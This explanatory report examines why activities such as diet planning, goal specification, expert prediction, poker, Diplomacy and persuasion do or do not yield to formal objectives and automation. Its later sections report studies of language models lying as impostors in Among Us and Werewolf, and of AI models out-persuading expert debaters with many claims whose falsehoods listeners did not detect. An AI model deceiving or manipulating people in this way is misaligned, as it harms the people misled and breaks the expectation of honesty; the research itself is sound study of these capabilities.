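# Why some human activities resist formal objectives and automation

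## What a formal objective is and what it requires

A formal objective is a rule, fixed in advance, that gives every possible outcome a number, called its score, or a place in a ranking, so that a procedure can search for the best outcome. A delivery firm looking for the shortest route through forty addresses has such a rule. So does a chess player, who ranks a win above a draw and a draw above a loss. Parents, novelists and city planners work without a formal objective. They can often tell good work from bad, but nobody has written a rule that ranks every possible childhood, novel or city, and any two people who tried would probably write different rules.

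A machine may do an activity to the standard its users accept, which is what automation means in this report, even though nobody has written that standard down. The lack of a written standard therefore does not by itself show that machines cannot do the work. An exact objective can also lead to an answer that nobody wants, as in the diet problem, a classic of applied mathematics.

### The diet problem

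In the 1940s experts had recommended plenty of "low-cost" diets to American consumers. The economist George Stigler noticed that none of them had determined the minimum cost of the nutrients they considered adequate, and Stigler (1945), in *The Cost of Subsistence*, set out to do it. He took 77 foods at 1939 prices and nine requirements for an adult: energy, protein, calcium, iron and five vitamins. Write xⱼ for the amount of food j eaten in a year, cⱼ for its price, aᵢⱼ for the quantity of nutrient i in one unit of food j, and bᵢ for the year's requirement of that nutrient. The problem is then to

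minimise c₁x₁ + … + c₇₇x₇₇, subject to aᵢ₁x₁ + … + aᵢ₇₇x₇₇ ≥ bᵢ for each nutrient i, with no xⱼ below zero.

The cost is the objective. The nine inequalities are constraints, which exclude some diets without ranking the rest.

Stigler knew of no technique for solving such a system, so he reasoned his way to a diet costing $39.93 a year, about 11 cents a day. He did not claim it was the cheapest possible. A forum post, *Stigler Diet*, lists the quantities as 370 pounds of wheat flour, 285 pounds of dried navy beans, 111 pounds of cabbage, 23 pounds of spinach and 57 cans of evaporated milk.

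The exact answer came from linear programming, which optimises a sum like this one under constraints like these. George Dantzig developed it for the US Air Force in 1947. Military planners at the time faced an astronomical number of possible plans. They relied on experience and "mature judgment" to pick one, according to *The Cult of Optimization*, an essay in The Ideas Letter. Dantzig's simplex method treats the adequate diets as the points of a many-sided solid and moves from corner to corner, never raising the cost, until no neighbouring corner is cheaper. Dantzig (1990) recalled in *The Diet Problem* that nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 man-days on Stigler's data. Their diet cost $39.69, 24 cents less than Stigler's, and had beef liver in place of the evaporated milk.

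The answer comes with a proof that no adequate diet is cheaper. Suppose someone assigns each nutrient an imaginary price so that no food's nutrients are worth more than the food costs. Any adequate diet must then cost at least as much as the nine requirements are worth at those prices. If they are worth $39.69, no adequate diet can cost less, and anyone can check the arithmetic without repeating the search. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives certificates of this kind as an example of work that might need a powerful computer to do but only a phone to check.

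The mathematics also explains why the diet is so dull. A corner of the solid never uses more foods than there are constraints, so the simplex method returns at most nine of the 77 foods. The formula has no term for taste or variety, and such a term might have added more. Stigler, facing ridicule, insisted that "No one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone."

In the early 1950s, when his doctor told him to lose weight, Dantzig set up a diet program on an IBM 701 computer at the RAND Corporation, with more than 500 foods and a ceiling of 1,500 calories a day. He wanted to maximise the feeling of fullness, so he needed a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what he cared about. He chose the weight of the food minus its water. The first optimal diet included 500 gallons of vinegar because his data source mistakenly listed vinegar as containing no water. The next day's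 menu included 200 bouillon cubes because of a gap in the formula itself, which set no limit on salt. When Dantzig asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements had no such limit, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much salt. Dantzig capped the cubes at three a day and got two pounds of bran. When he capped the bran, he got two pounds of blackstrap molasses. Finally, his wife Anne used the good ideas from the menus to put him on a diet of her own, and he lost 22 pounds.

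Each repair depended on someone who could recognise a bad dinner when they saw it but couldn't have listed in advance everything that makes a dinner bad. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, draws that lesson from Stigler's diet in an interview with the BCG Henderson Institute, *The Irrational Decision with Ben Recht*. He says it is "so hard to write down all of the rules" that one wants to capture.

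Dantzig learned of his omissions within a day, but such omissions can take much longer to discover. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) retells the story of eighteenth-century German foresters who replanted whole forests for timber yield, in even rows with no undergrowth. Yields rose and the method became a world standard. Generations later, the soil degraded, and disease and storms brought the trees down.

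Stigler's formula is still useful because it answers the question he asked, which was how little an adequate diet could cost. *Updated Study Shows Baseline Annual Diet Costs Less for Women Than Men* (INFORMS, 2000) traces the development of the Thrifty Food Plan, which the US government used to set food-stamp allotments, to his problem. Wallingford and Masters (2025) describe the problem's wide use in research and teaching. But even the constraints changed over time. Bassi (1976) pointed out that nutritionists by then recognised almost twice as many basic requirements as in 1945.

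### What a reward presupposes

Stigler's rule ranks finished diets, but a goal that someone pursues over time needs a rule that ranks whole courses of events. In reinforcement learning, where an AI system learns by trial and error, that rule takes the form of a reward, a number that the system receives after each action and learns to accumulate. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed the reward hypothesis, that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of such a number. If it is true without exception, every goal has a formal objective, including the goals of parents and planners, even though nobody has written theirs down yet.

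In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out which goals the reward hypothesis is true of. They represent a goal as a preference relation over histories. A history is a sequence of observations and actions, and a transition is a single step in that sequence. A ≿ B means that A is at least as good as B, where A and B can be histories or lotteries that yield different histories with known probabilities. For the hypothesis to hold, the relation must satisfy five axioms, four of which come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's utility theory.

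A relation is *complete* if, for any A and B, A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both. Suppose a woman must choose between a job near her ageing father and a job in the field she loves, and finds neither better. If she were indifferent, a slightly higher salary for one job would make her choose it. Often it would not, and in that case she has not ranked the two jobs at all, even as equals.

A preference relation ≿ is *transitive* if A ≿ B and B ≿ C together imply A ≿ C. A man comparing three flats, each slightly larger and more expensive than the last, might violate this condition. He prefers the larger flat in each neighbouring pair because the extra rent is trivial, but he prefers the smallest flat to the largest because the total difference in rent is not. His preferences form a cycle, so no assignment of numbers to the flats can reproduce them.

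*Independence* means that mixing the same third option into both options, in the same proportion, does not change the preference between them. Formally, A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≿ pB + (1−p)C, for any C and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1. Many people would take a certain $300 over an 80% chance of $400, but would take a 20% chance of $400 over a 25% chance of $300. This reversal violates independence, because the second pair of offers is the first pair with a 75% chance of nothing mixed into each.

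*Continuity* means that whenever A ≿ B ≿ C, some probability p makes the lottery pA + (1−p)C exactly as good as B. A father who would accept no risk whatever to his child's life for the sake of ten dollars has no such break-even point. If the risk is zero he takes the money, and at any higher risk he refuses. (He may still drive the child across town to save ten dollars, in which case his conduct and his professed goal express different preferences.)

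Bowling and colleagues added the last axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Write t·A for transition t followed by A, and ∼ for "exactly as good as". For every t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

[1/(1+γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1+γ(t))] B ∼ [1/(1+γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1+γ(t))] A.

Under this axiom, putting the same event before two histories can shrink the difference in value between them, by a factor that depends only on the event, but cannot reverse which one is preferred. Preferences about meals can easily violate it. Someone who prefers curry to pasta for dinner will often prefer pasta after having curry for lunch, so adding the same lunch before both dinners reverses the preference.

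The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are enough to produce numbers, by a construction that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) set out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. Give the best outcome the value 1 and the worst the value 0. For anything in between, find the probability p at which a person is indifferent between having it for certain and taking a lottery with chance p of the best outcome and 1−p of the worst, and let p be its value. But these values belong to entire histories, so a reward derived from them might depend on everything since the beginning, which a real system could not store. Temporal γ-indifference removes the dependence. The value u of a history then obeys a recursion:

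u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with u = 0 for the empty history.

Here r(t) is the reward for transition t, h is the sequence of transitions that follows it, and γ(t) is the discount applied to the value of h. Three transitions with rewards of 5, 3 and 2 and a constant discount of 0.9 are worth 5 + 0.9 × (3 + 0.9 × 2) = 9.32.

The theorem shows that a preference relation satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are functions r and γ whose expected total ranks every lottery over histories just as the relation does. When the axioms are satisfied, an efficient algorithm can construct these functions. Whether Sutton's hypothesis holds for a particular goal therefore depends on whether the preferences that express that goal satisfy the axioms. The theorem neither affirms nor refutes the hypothesis for all goals at once.

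Some ordinary goals fail these requirements. A taxi firm might want the highest earnings, provided its cars are on time or early on average. Plan A earns $10 a trip and arrives on time. Plan B earns $20 but arrives a minute late, so the firm prefers A. Plan C earns nothing and arrives two minutes early. If the firm uses C for half its trips and either A or B for the other half, both mixtures meet the punctuality condition, but the one with B earns twice as much. The firm now prefers the mixture with B, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give an example of this form, and another in which a similar goal violates continuity. Stigler's constraints didn't cause this problem because his diets involved no chance.

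Other failures can be repaired. If the system's record of dinner includes what lunch was, an ordinary reward can assign different values to curry after curry and curry after salad. Bowling and colleagues also answer the objection that real people are irrational by distinguishing a goal from people's behaviour in pursuit of it. The man with the three flats, for example, may have made a mistake that he would correct if someone showed it to him. This answer seems right for circular preferences but is less convincing for completeness, since the woman with two job offers can reflect for a month and still be unable to rank them.

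*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) addresses this point, and David Abel is also a co-author of the theorem. The paper draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who holds that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in a particular respect, such as mass or length. Likewise, there may be no common measure for a walk on the beach and breakfast, or for happiness and justice, yet anyone who writes a reward function has to rank them. Abel and colleagues would keep using rewards, but they ask designers to know which goals the axioms exclude and to stay open to other ways of describing goals. People often choose between incomparable goods, but their choices need not reveal a ranking, as a defender of rewards might claim, because someone can toss a coin between two jobs without finding out which is better.

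### Four ways to lack a usable objective

The theorem assumes a single preference relation that stays the same while the system acts, and a world that responds only to what the system observes and does. Real activities violate these assumptions in several ways.

An activity may have *no agreed score*. The people affected rank the outcomes differently or cannot rank them, and even if each person's preferences satisfied all five axioms, they would not all share one preference relation. With a *shifting goal*, the activity itself or the way someone measures it changes the aim, so a reward function that fits a person's preferences at the start may misrank the outcomes by the end. In *mutual modelling*, each party predicts the others and acts on what it thinks they predict. The score can be clear, as it is when poker players count their chips, but how well a strategy scores depends on what the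 opponents expect, and they revise their expectations. An activity with *hidden rules* may have an exact objective that the participant does not know and must discover by acting. Most of the cases from poker to scientific research combine at least two of these features.

James Carse had earlier drawn a different distinction, between finite games, which people play to win, and infinite games, which they play to continue playing. Venkatesh Rao's 2016 Ribbonfarm essay *Human-Complete Problems* builds on this distinction. Go is a finite game, but making a living as Lee Sedol, the Go champion whom the program AlphaGo had just beaten, is an infinite one because it also involves awards, rivals, meals and whatever else comes up. Rao calls the hardest infinite games "human complete", after the names computer scientists give to classes of hard problems. He supposes that each contains a largest part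 that a fixed procedure could handle, but he does not claim to know whether anything lies outside that part. He also says it is not obvious that AI cannot play infinite games.

The goal of continuing a game is easier to formalize than it sounds. A reward of 1 for every day the game goes on, with no discount, satisfies the recursion above. The hard part is deciding what counts as still playing. If only days count, a marriage in which neither spouse can afford to move out scores as well as a happy one. Rao faces the same problem when he imagines giving a machine the goal "survive at any cost, and make it interesting", because nobody has a way to measure interest as easily as days of survival.

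### Measurement and mechanisation

Recht argues in *The Irrational Decision* (2026) that if people can measure why humans might do better than machines at some task, they can build machines that do better than humans. He also argues that they cannot mechanise a task unless they can state the actions, the outcomes and the metric. *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*, a review in Programmable Mutter, quotes the book's central passage, which makes this argument.

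The first half of this claim has unusually good evidence, going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl. In 1954 Meehl asked whether an expert using judgement or a statistical rule predicts better when both have the same information. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reviews the record. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored parole candidates in Illinois 0 or 1 on each of 21 factors and added up the points. Of 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors, one committed another crime; of 25 men with fewer than five, 19 did. Burgess also compared a simple cut-off at ten factors with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. Forecasts that a man was safe to parole were right 86% of the time for the cut-off, and 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. Forecasts that he was likely to violate parole were right 51% of the time for the cut-off, and 30% and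 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the rule had to make a forecast for everyone.

Later studies found similar results. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues collected 136 such comparisons. The mechanical method was better by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two were roughly equal in 48%, and the experts were substantially better in less than 6%. In a 2006 collection of 48 predictions, statistics did better in 52%, the two were comparable in 38%, and the experts did better in 10%.

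Recht thinks that the rules of the contest all but guarantee this. Sort people into groups with identical data, and let q be the share of a group for whom the event occurred. A forecaster who sees only those data must give the whole group the same probability p. One standard penalty, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not. The group's average penalty is

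q(p−1)² + (1−q)p²,

which is smallest when p = q. The best forecast is simply the group's own frequency, and if the future resembles the past, a table of past frequencies will come close to it. An expert with the same data can equal that forecast and cannot improve on it. Recht calls the phenomenon metrical determinism: whoever picks the metric has thereby picked the best procedure.

Meehl considered a case in which an expert should overrule a statistical table. The table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg, and an expert who knows this will rightly ignore the table. Meehl argued that experts' claims to have found such exceptions are also predictions, and that someone can count how often they come true.

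The derivation identifies the best rule in hindsight, but it does not guarantee that a rule built from last decade's records will work next year. Recht warns that such rules become outdated as populations change. Medical risk assessments, for example, can stay the same for decades even though they lose their value within years. Meehl limited his conclusion to questions with a short list of possible answers and machine-readable data, and he considered expertise indispensable for open-ended questions.

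AI benchmarks follow the same pattern as Meehl's contest. Researchers share a dataset, agree on a task and a score, and compare results. The tasks that suit this format have clear outcomes and good data, and optimisation also handles those tasks well. Machines therefore look strongest on work that can be measured, and their benchmark victories are weak evidence of how well they would do work that nobody has managed to turn into a benchmark. Dan Davies, in *everything is a nail, or at least it ought to be*, his review of the book in Back of Mind, argues that the real decision comes earlier, when someone chooses what to measure, often because it is convenient.

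Jason Wei, who was at OpenAI when he wrote *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, is far more optimistic than Recht but agrees with him about benchmarks. Wei proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A verifier is a procedure that checks whether an output is right, and a good one does so reliably and with little effort. Wei lists five conditions for this: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. He observes that virtually every popular benchmark of the past ten years meets the first four conditions but not the fifth, and that a benchmark that didn't meet all of the first four would have struggled to become popular.

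Easy checking helps a system learn because it can make an enormous number of attempts and learn from the result of each. Wing's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, an investor's account, names mathematics and code as the best fit for this approach. It cites the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42. Anyone can check the cost of Stigler's menu in a minute, but other claims about diet are much harder to check. Wei's example is the advice to eat only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and would take years to test on a population.

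Wei also predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify, though the condition "possible to solve" makes this hard to refute. More usefully, he notes that people can make tasks easier to verify. An answer key makes a hard mathematics problem trivial to mark, and a thorough set of tests makes a program much easier to check. People can therefore expand what machines can learn this way by putting more effort into building checks. Poor checks create a different problem, because a measure tends to stop tracking quality once people or programs aim at it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

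### Skill without a written standard

The second half of Recht's claim, that people cannot mechanise what they cannot cleanly specify, is much harder to defend. Recht writes that nobody knows how to turn "good driver" into a clean statistical outcome. Yet Programmable Mutter, discussing that remark, acknowledges that self-driving cars have become plausible in many more environments than before, though plenty of edge cases remain. Recht could answer that engineers did specify sensor readings, steering angles and collisions. That is true, but they still have not specified good driving.

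The older form of the worry comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that people know more than they can tell. If a worker cannot state the rules she follows, no programmer can write them into a machine, a problem economists call Polanyi's paradox. Meehl's experts were in this position, since by clinical judgement he meant whatever informal process goes on in a specialist's head. People also cannot state the rules they follow when they recognise a face or open a door latch, and these tasks proved far harder for early AI than chess.

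The paradox stops programmers who have to write the rules by hand, but a learning system can get the rules in other ways. Engineers can record what skilled people do and train the system to predict it. They can ask people which of two outputs is better and turn the answers into a reward, a method that matters most for fiction. They can have the system play an enormous number of games against itself and reinforce whatever leads to wins. They can also give it problems, check only its final answers, and reinforce the attempts that got the right answer.

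Which of these will work depends on whether a task lacks only an explicit method or a formal objective as well. A Go master may be unable to explain why a move is good, but she knows exactly what counts as winning, so a program can learn the method from self-play or checked outcomes. A novelist has neither an explicit method nor a formal objective. Self-play can't teach a program to write novels because there is no rule for deciding which novel wins. The program can still learn from examples and ratings, since readers who can't define a good story can say which of two they prefer.

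Training on examples also minimises a number, usually the error in predicting them, but this number measures resemblance to the examples, so it is not a formal objective for the activity itself. A system that copied average drivers perfectly would get the best possible training score but drive no better than average. Users decide whether the automation has succeeded, and no certificate like the one for the $39.69 diet can show that nothing better exists.

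Examples can also leave out what a behaviour means. Schmer-Galunder doubts that designers can infer human values from behaviour at all, and borrows the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's illustration that a wink, a twitch and a parody of a wink are the same movement of the eyelid. This ambiguity hardly matters for steering a car, and a fuller record of the situation would often be enough to distinguish the three. Ratings have a different problem when raters disagree. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues also covers designers who convey their goals through demonstrations or comparisons, provided that a single set of preferences satisfying the axioms underlies them. Raters who disagree may have no such set as a group, and a reward fitted to their answers can then rank outputs in an order that none of them holds.

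## Poker: opponents who model each other under fixed rules

Poker has a clear score, but players hide their cards and try to outguess each other. In no-limit Texas hold'em, the version AI researchers have studied most, each player gets two private cards and shares up to five face-up cards with the table. Over four rounds of betting, a player can fold, match the current bet, or raise by any amount up to their whole stack. Someone with a weak hand can therefore win by betting as if it were strong. Programs still beat top professionals at the two-player game in 2017 and at the six-player game in 2019, mainly by betting in ways that made their hands hard to infer.

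### A bluff in numbers

Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and all five shared cards are out. Alice has either a certain winner or a worthless hand. Bob's hand would beat the worthless hand but lose to the winner. Alice may bet 100. If she does, Bob must either fold and give up the pot, or call by putting in 100 of his own.

If Alice never bluffs, Bob should fold to every bet. If she bluffs too often, he should always call. Let b be the share of her bets that are bluffs. A call wins Bob 200 chips (the pot and her bet) when she is bluffing and costs him 100 when she is not, so on average it is worth

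200b − 100(1 − b) = 300b − 100.

This is zero when b = 1/3. If one bet in three is a bluff, Bob does equally well by calling and by folding. His own rate comes from the same reasoning about Alice. Let c be the chance that he calls. A bluff wins her the pot of 100 when he folds and costs her 100 when he calls, so it is worth

100(1 − c) − 100c = 100 − 200c,

which is zero when c = 1/2. Bob should call half the time.

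Neither calculation depends on the other person's character. Suppose Alice gets winners and worthless hands equally often. To make one bet in three a bluff, she bets all her winners and half her worthless hands. If Bob always folds, she wins 100 with each winner and each bluff, which averages 75 over all her hands. If he always calls, she wins 200 with each winner and loses 100 with each bluff, which also averages 75. But her average drops to 50 if she bluffs with every worthless hand and Bob notices and always calls, or if she never bluffs and he notices and always folds.

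### Why the strategy cannot lose on average

An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own, and the two rates above form one. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's winnings are the other's losses, an equilibrium strategy also comes with a guarantee. Suppose Alice averages v at the equilibrium, so Bob averages −v. By definition Bob cannot do better than −v by changing his play alone. Whatever he believes about Alice and however he acts on it, he gets −v or less, so she gets v or more. (In the example the two results add up to the 100 chips already in the pot instead of zero, but the argument is the same.)

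One position may be better than the other, as Alice's is here. If the players alternate positions over a match, the advantages cancel out, and a player who sticks to the equilibrium strategy averages at least zero before the house takes its fee, though they can still lose on any particular evening because of bad cards.

The guarantee is only a minimum. If Bob always folds, Alice can bluff every time and win 100 instead of 75. She can therefore win more by reading an opponent correctly than by playing the equilibrium strategy, but she has to give up the balance that protects her if she has misread him.

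### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Full hold'em is too large to solve with two lines of algebra. The two-player no-limit game has more than 10¹⁶⁴ positions, according to *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026). The standard way to approximate an equilibrium is counterfactual regret minimisation, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007. A program plays every seat against itself and keeps a record for each decision point, defined by everything the player can see: their own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far.

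1. Give every action at every decision point a starting probability.
2. Work out each action's counterfactual value. This is the payoff the player would average by steering towards that decision point and taking that action there, with the hidden cards weighted by how likely the deal and the opponent's current strategy make them.
3. Subtract the value of the player's current mix of actions. The difference is the regret for that action. Add it to a running total R.
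4. In the next round, play each action in proportion to its total if the total is positive, and otherwise not at all. If no total is positive, choose evenly.
5. Repeat many times, and output the average of the strategies from all rounds.

The fourth step gives action a the probability max(R(a), 0) / Σ max(R(a′), 0), where the sum runs over all actions at that decision point.

Suppose the program starts with Alice betting every hand and Bob calling half the time. Half her bets are bluffs, so a call is worth ½ × 200 − ½ × 100 = 50, a fold is worth 0 and Bob's current mix is worth 25. His regret is 25 for calling and −25 for folding, so in the next round he calls every time. Bluffing now loses money, so Alice soon stops. Bob then keeps calling and losing to her winning hands until his regrets lead him to fold more often, which makes bluffing profitable again. The strategies keep cycling, but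 their averages approach the equilibrium, in which Alice bluffs with half her worthless hands and Bob calls half her bets.

Total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so regret per round shrinks towards zero. In a two-player zero-sum game, this makes the average strategies approach an equilibrium. In 2015 a team led by Michael Bowling used a faster variant of this method to solve two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes. A lifetime of play would not be enough to distinguish their solution from an exact one. Libratus, a no-limit program that beat four professionals in 2017, used more than 15 million core-hours of computing, according to Li and colleagues.

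### Pluribus and the missing guarantee

With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy can lose on average. Suppose three people each show heads or tails at the same moment, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them a chip. If all three toss fair coins, they break even, and none of them can gain by changing alone. But if two of them show heads every time, the third, still tossing a coin, differs half the time and loses an average of one chip a round. The two could do this out of shared habit, without a secret agreement. A mistake in a two-player game can only benefit the opponent, but with more players it may benefit a third person instead.

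In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm (2019) therefore tested whether the method would win in practice without the guarantee. Their program, Pluribus, first played against copies of itself for eight days on one 64-core server, using a version of counterfactual regret minimisation that samples hands instead of examining them all. During a match it refined the resulting strategy by searching a limited distance ahead, allowing for opponents who might fold, call or raise more often later in the hand. Before each move it calculated what it would do with every hand it could be holding, and balanced its bets across them so that a large bet did not give away a strong hand.

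In the main experiment, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time. The researchers chose them from a pool of thirteen, each of whom had won more than a million dollars at poker, and divided $50,000 among them according to their results. After a statistical correction for luck, Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. A program that was only breaking even would do this well about 3% of the time. In a second experiment, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus, which could not share information. The copies won 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.5.

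*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) gives about 5 big blinds per 100 hands as a strong professional's usual win rate, presumably against weaker opponents than those Pluribus faced. Pluribus never adjusted to the habits of the people it played. It estimated what cards they might hold based on its own strategy, not by studying how they played. Mutual modelling alone therefore did not prevent automation. Poker's rules also made automation easier, because they forbid collusion and leave players few chances to join forces against one opponent.

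Programmable Mutter says that professionals began, in response, to memorise tables from poker-solving programs so that they could play "game theory optimal" in big tournaments. Daphne Koller, whose research had made poker much easier to compute, eventually left game theory. She told Recht that when she simulated complex systems, treating people's decisions as random got her 90% of the way to a solution. Treating decisions as random is of little use to someone who needs allies.

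### Diplomacy and the need for human partners

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players fight for control of pre-World War I Europe. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves simultaneously, and no promise is binding. An army can rarely advance without support, often from another player's army, so a player who cooperates with nobody usually loses.

Self-play is less reliable in such a game because players who only face each other can settle on any convention that works among themselves. Drivers who all keep left are as safe as drivers who all keep right, but the two groups can't safely share a road. Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta ran into this problem when they trained a program, without human data, to play a version of Diplomacy that bans communication between players (*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, 2021). The program reached superhuman level with two players, but with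 seven, its strategy was incompatible with those of programs that had learned from human games.

The same thing happens in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other a limited number of hints. In *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) trained agents on recorded games and found that they scored well with familiar partners but much worse with new ones, because they had learned meanings for the hints that new partners didn't share.

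Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, used records of human games to learn how people play and talk. It predicted what each player would do from the position and the conversation, then looked for a better plan of its own. The search maximised, in simplified form,

expected result − λ × (distance from predicted human play),

where a larger λ keeps the plan closer to what a person would do. Cicero then wrote messages to fit the moves it planned for itself and hoped to see from its partner, and filters discarded messages that made no sense or revealed too much. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league with 82 human players, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

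Unlike Pluribus, Cicero needed a model of people, but its negotiating skill is less certain than its results suggest. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen further games. Cicero consistently outplayed people but had difficulty with deception and persuasion, so much of its success seems to have come from tactics.

### Are language models easy to read?

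In *Experts Have World Models. LLMs Have Word Models* (February 2026), Ankit Maloo argued that language models have a general weakness in dealing with opponents. His first example is an office message. A new employee needs an overloaded designer, Priya, to review some mockups, and ChatGPT drafts a polite request that ends with "no rush". A friend in finance judges the text and thinks it is perfect. A colleague who knows Priya considers how she will respond, predicts that she will put it below every request with a deadline, and suggests asking for 15 minutes before Friday about one specific problem.

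Maloo thinks the usual training puts language models in the friend's position. Human raters reward answers that look helpful and balanced, without waiting to see how a counterparty responds. Experts learn when opponents counter them, as traders do when rivals detect their signals. A person negotiating with a language model can make an extreme opening offer, bluff, or probe until the model's pattern becomes clear. Telling the model to be aggressive only gives the opponent a different pattern to find. Maloo doubts that greater intelligence will fix this. He wants developers to train models on the outcomes of encounters with opponents who adapt, though he concedes that nobody knows whether an email was right until the negotiation closes.

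His use of Pluribus weakens the argument. He faults language models for not adjusting when someone is observing them, as he thinks Pluribus does, but Pluribus didn't adjust to its opponents either. Alice could announce that one in three of her bets is a bluff, and Bob would gain nothing from knowing it. An opponent can exploit a consistent strategy only if it mixes its plays in the wrong proportions. In a negotiation, though, both sides may gain or lose together and nobody has calculated the right proportions, so noticing that the other side is probing could matter much more.

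Poker gives some direct support to his claim about readability. Provost and colleagues, who work for a company that sells poker training, had each of 14 language models play 5,000 two-player hands against the company's near-equilibrium program, and all of them lost. GPT-4 lost 136.2 big blinds per 100 hands, about twice as much as a player who folded every hand would have, while the best model, GPT-5.3, lost 16. When an opponent opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 reraised only with its very best hands, so an attentive player could tell what it held. It also misread about 2% of its own hands, usually by confusing cards of the same suit with cards of different suits.

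The company's program does not exploit such patterns, because it doesn't adapt to opponents. Provost and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where someone who always plays rock still breaks even against an opponent who mixes evenly. The 16 big blinds therefore come from moves that lose even against an opponent who isn't watching for patterns. The models could lose more by being predictable against a player who studied them, but the benchmark does not measure how much. Such a player could exploit differences in style, which Vals AI's *Poker Agent* shows range from GPT-5.2's steady aggression over many hands to Gemini 3 Flash's more cautious selection.

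Some of the weakness has a simpler remedy than the new training Maloo wants. Li and colleagues gave language models a library of advice from experienced players, with software that selected the parts relevant to each decision and limited the model to reasonable actions. In May 2026 they reported that GPT-5.5's losses against the same program fell from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands, without further training. The advice drew on years of studying equilibrium play, so people supplied much of the balance that the model lacked. Language models can also write a program to play for them. Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, entered such programs in a six-player tournament, and Claude 4 Sonnet's program won. The programs played only one another, so the result does not show how they would do against professionals.

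In Werewolf, a few players secretly belong to a hostile team, and the rest try to identify them through discussion and votes. Google added Werewolf and poker to a public contest between models (*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, 2026). In early February, The Decoder reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the Werewolf ranking (*Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*). Such a ranking does not show whether a winner deceived anyone.

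Mirakhor tested this directly in the similar game Among Us, where impostors sabotage a crew and then lie about it in meetings. Over more than 8,700 games with 21 models, he asked the players at fixed points whom they suspected. Models' ratings as crew members correlated at 0.81 with their skill at detecting impostors. Their ratings as impostors correlated at only 0.22 with success at deception, and at 0.47 with a measure of survival. Among the open models, larger ones detected lies better but did not lie better. Maloo's account fits their poor deception, but it does not explain why models improve at judging other players without his proposed training.

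The evidence on negotiation is thinner and older. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues reported a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held more than 100,000 negotiations with one another. Warmer agents did better on all the main measures, although dominant agents were especially good at claiming a large share. This counts against the idea that a friendly manner is mainly a weakness. But only AI agents negotiated, so the competition did not test whether a skilled person could find and exploit an agent's habits.

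### AI against expert persuaders

If language models could only produce text that looks persuasive, they should do badly when researchers measure its effect on listeners. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured that effect in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), first released in June. Across 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, an AI model or a human tried to change the other person's mind, usually about a British policy question. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers did not tell them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

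AI models beat random members of the public by 8.2 points and the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6. The models also beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by one point, which could easily have been chance, and the AI still led by 4.1.

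When the researchers made the AI write at a debater's length and speed, it lost its lead and tied with the coached debaters. Its normal replies averaged 294 words and began within a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Under the limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. A persuader's share of false claims had almost no relation to whether listeners thought that persuader had made things up.

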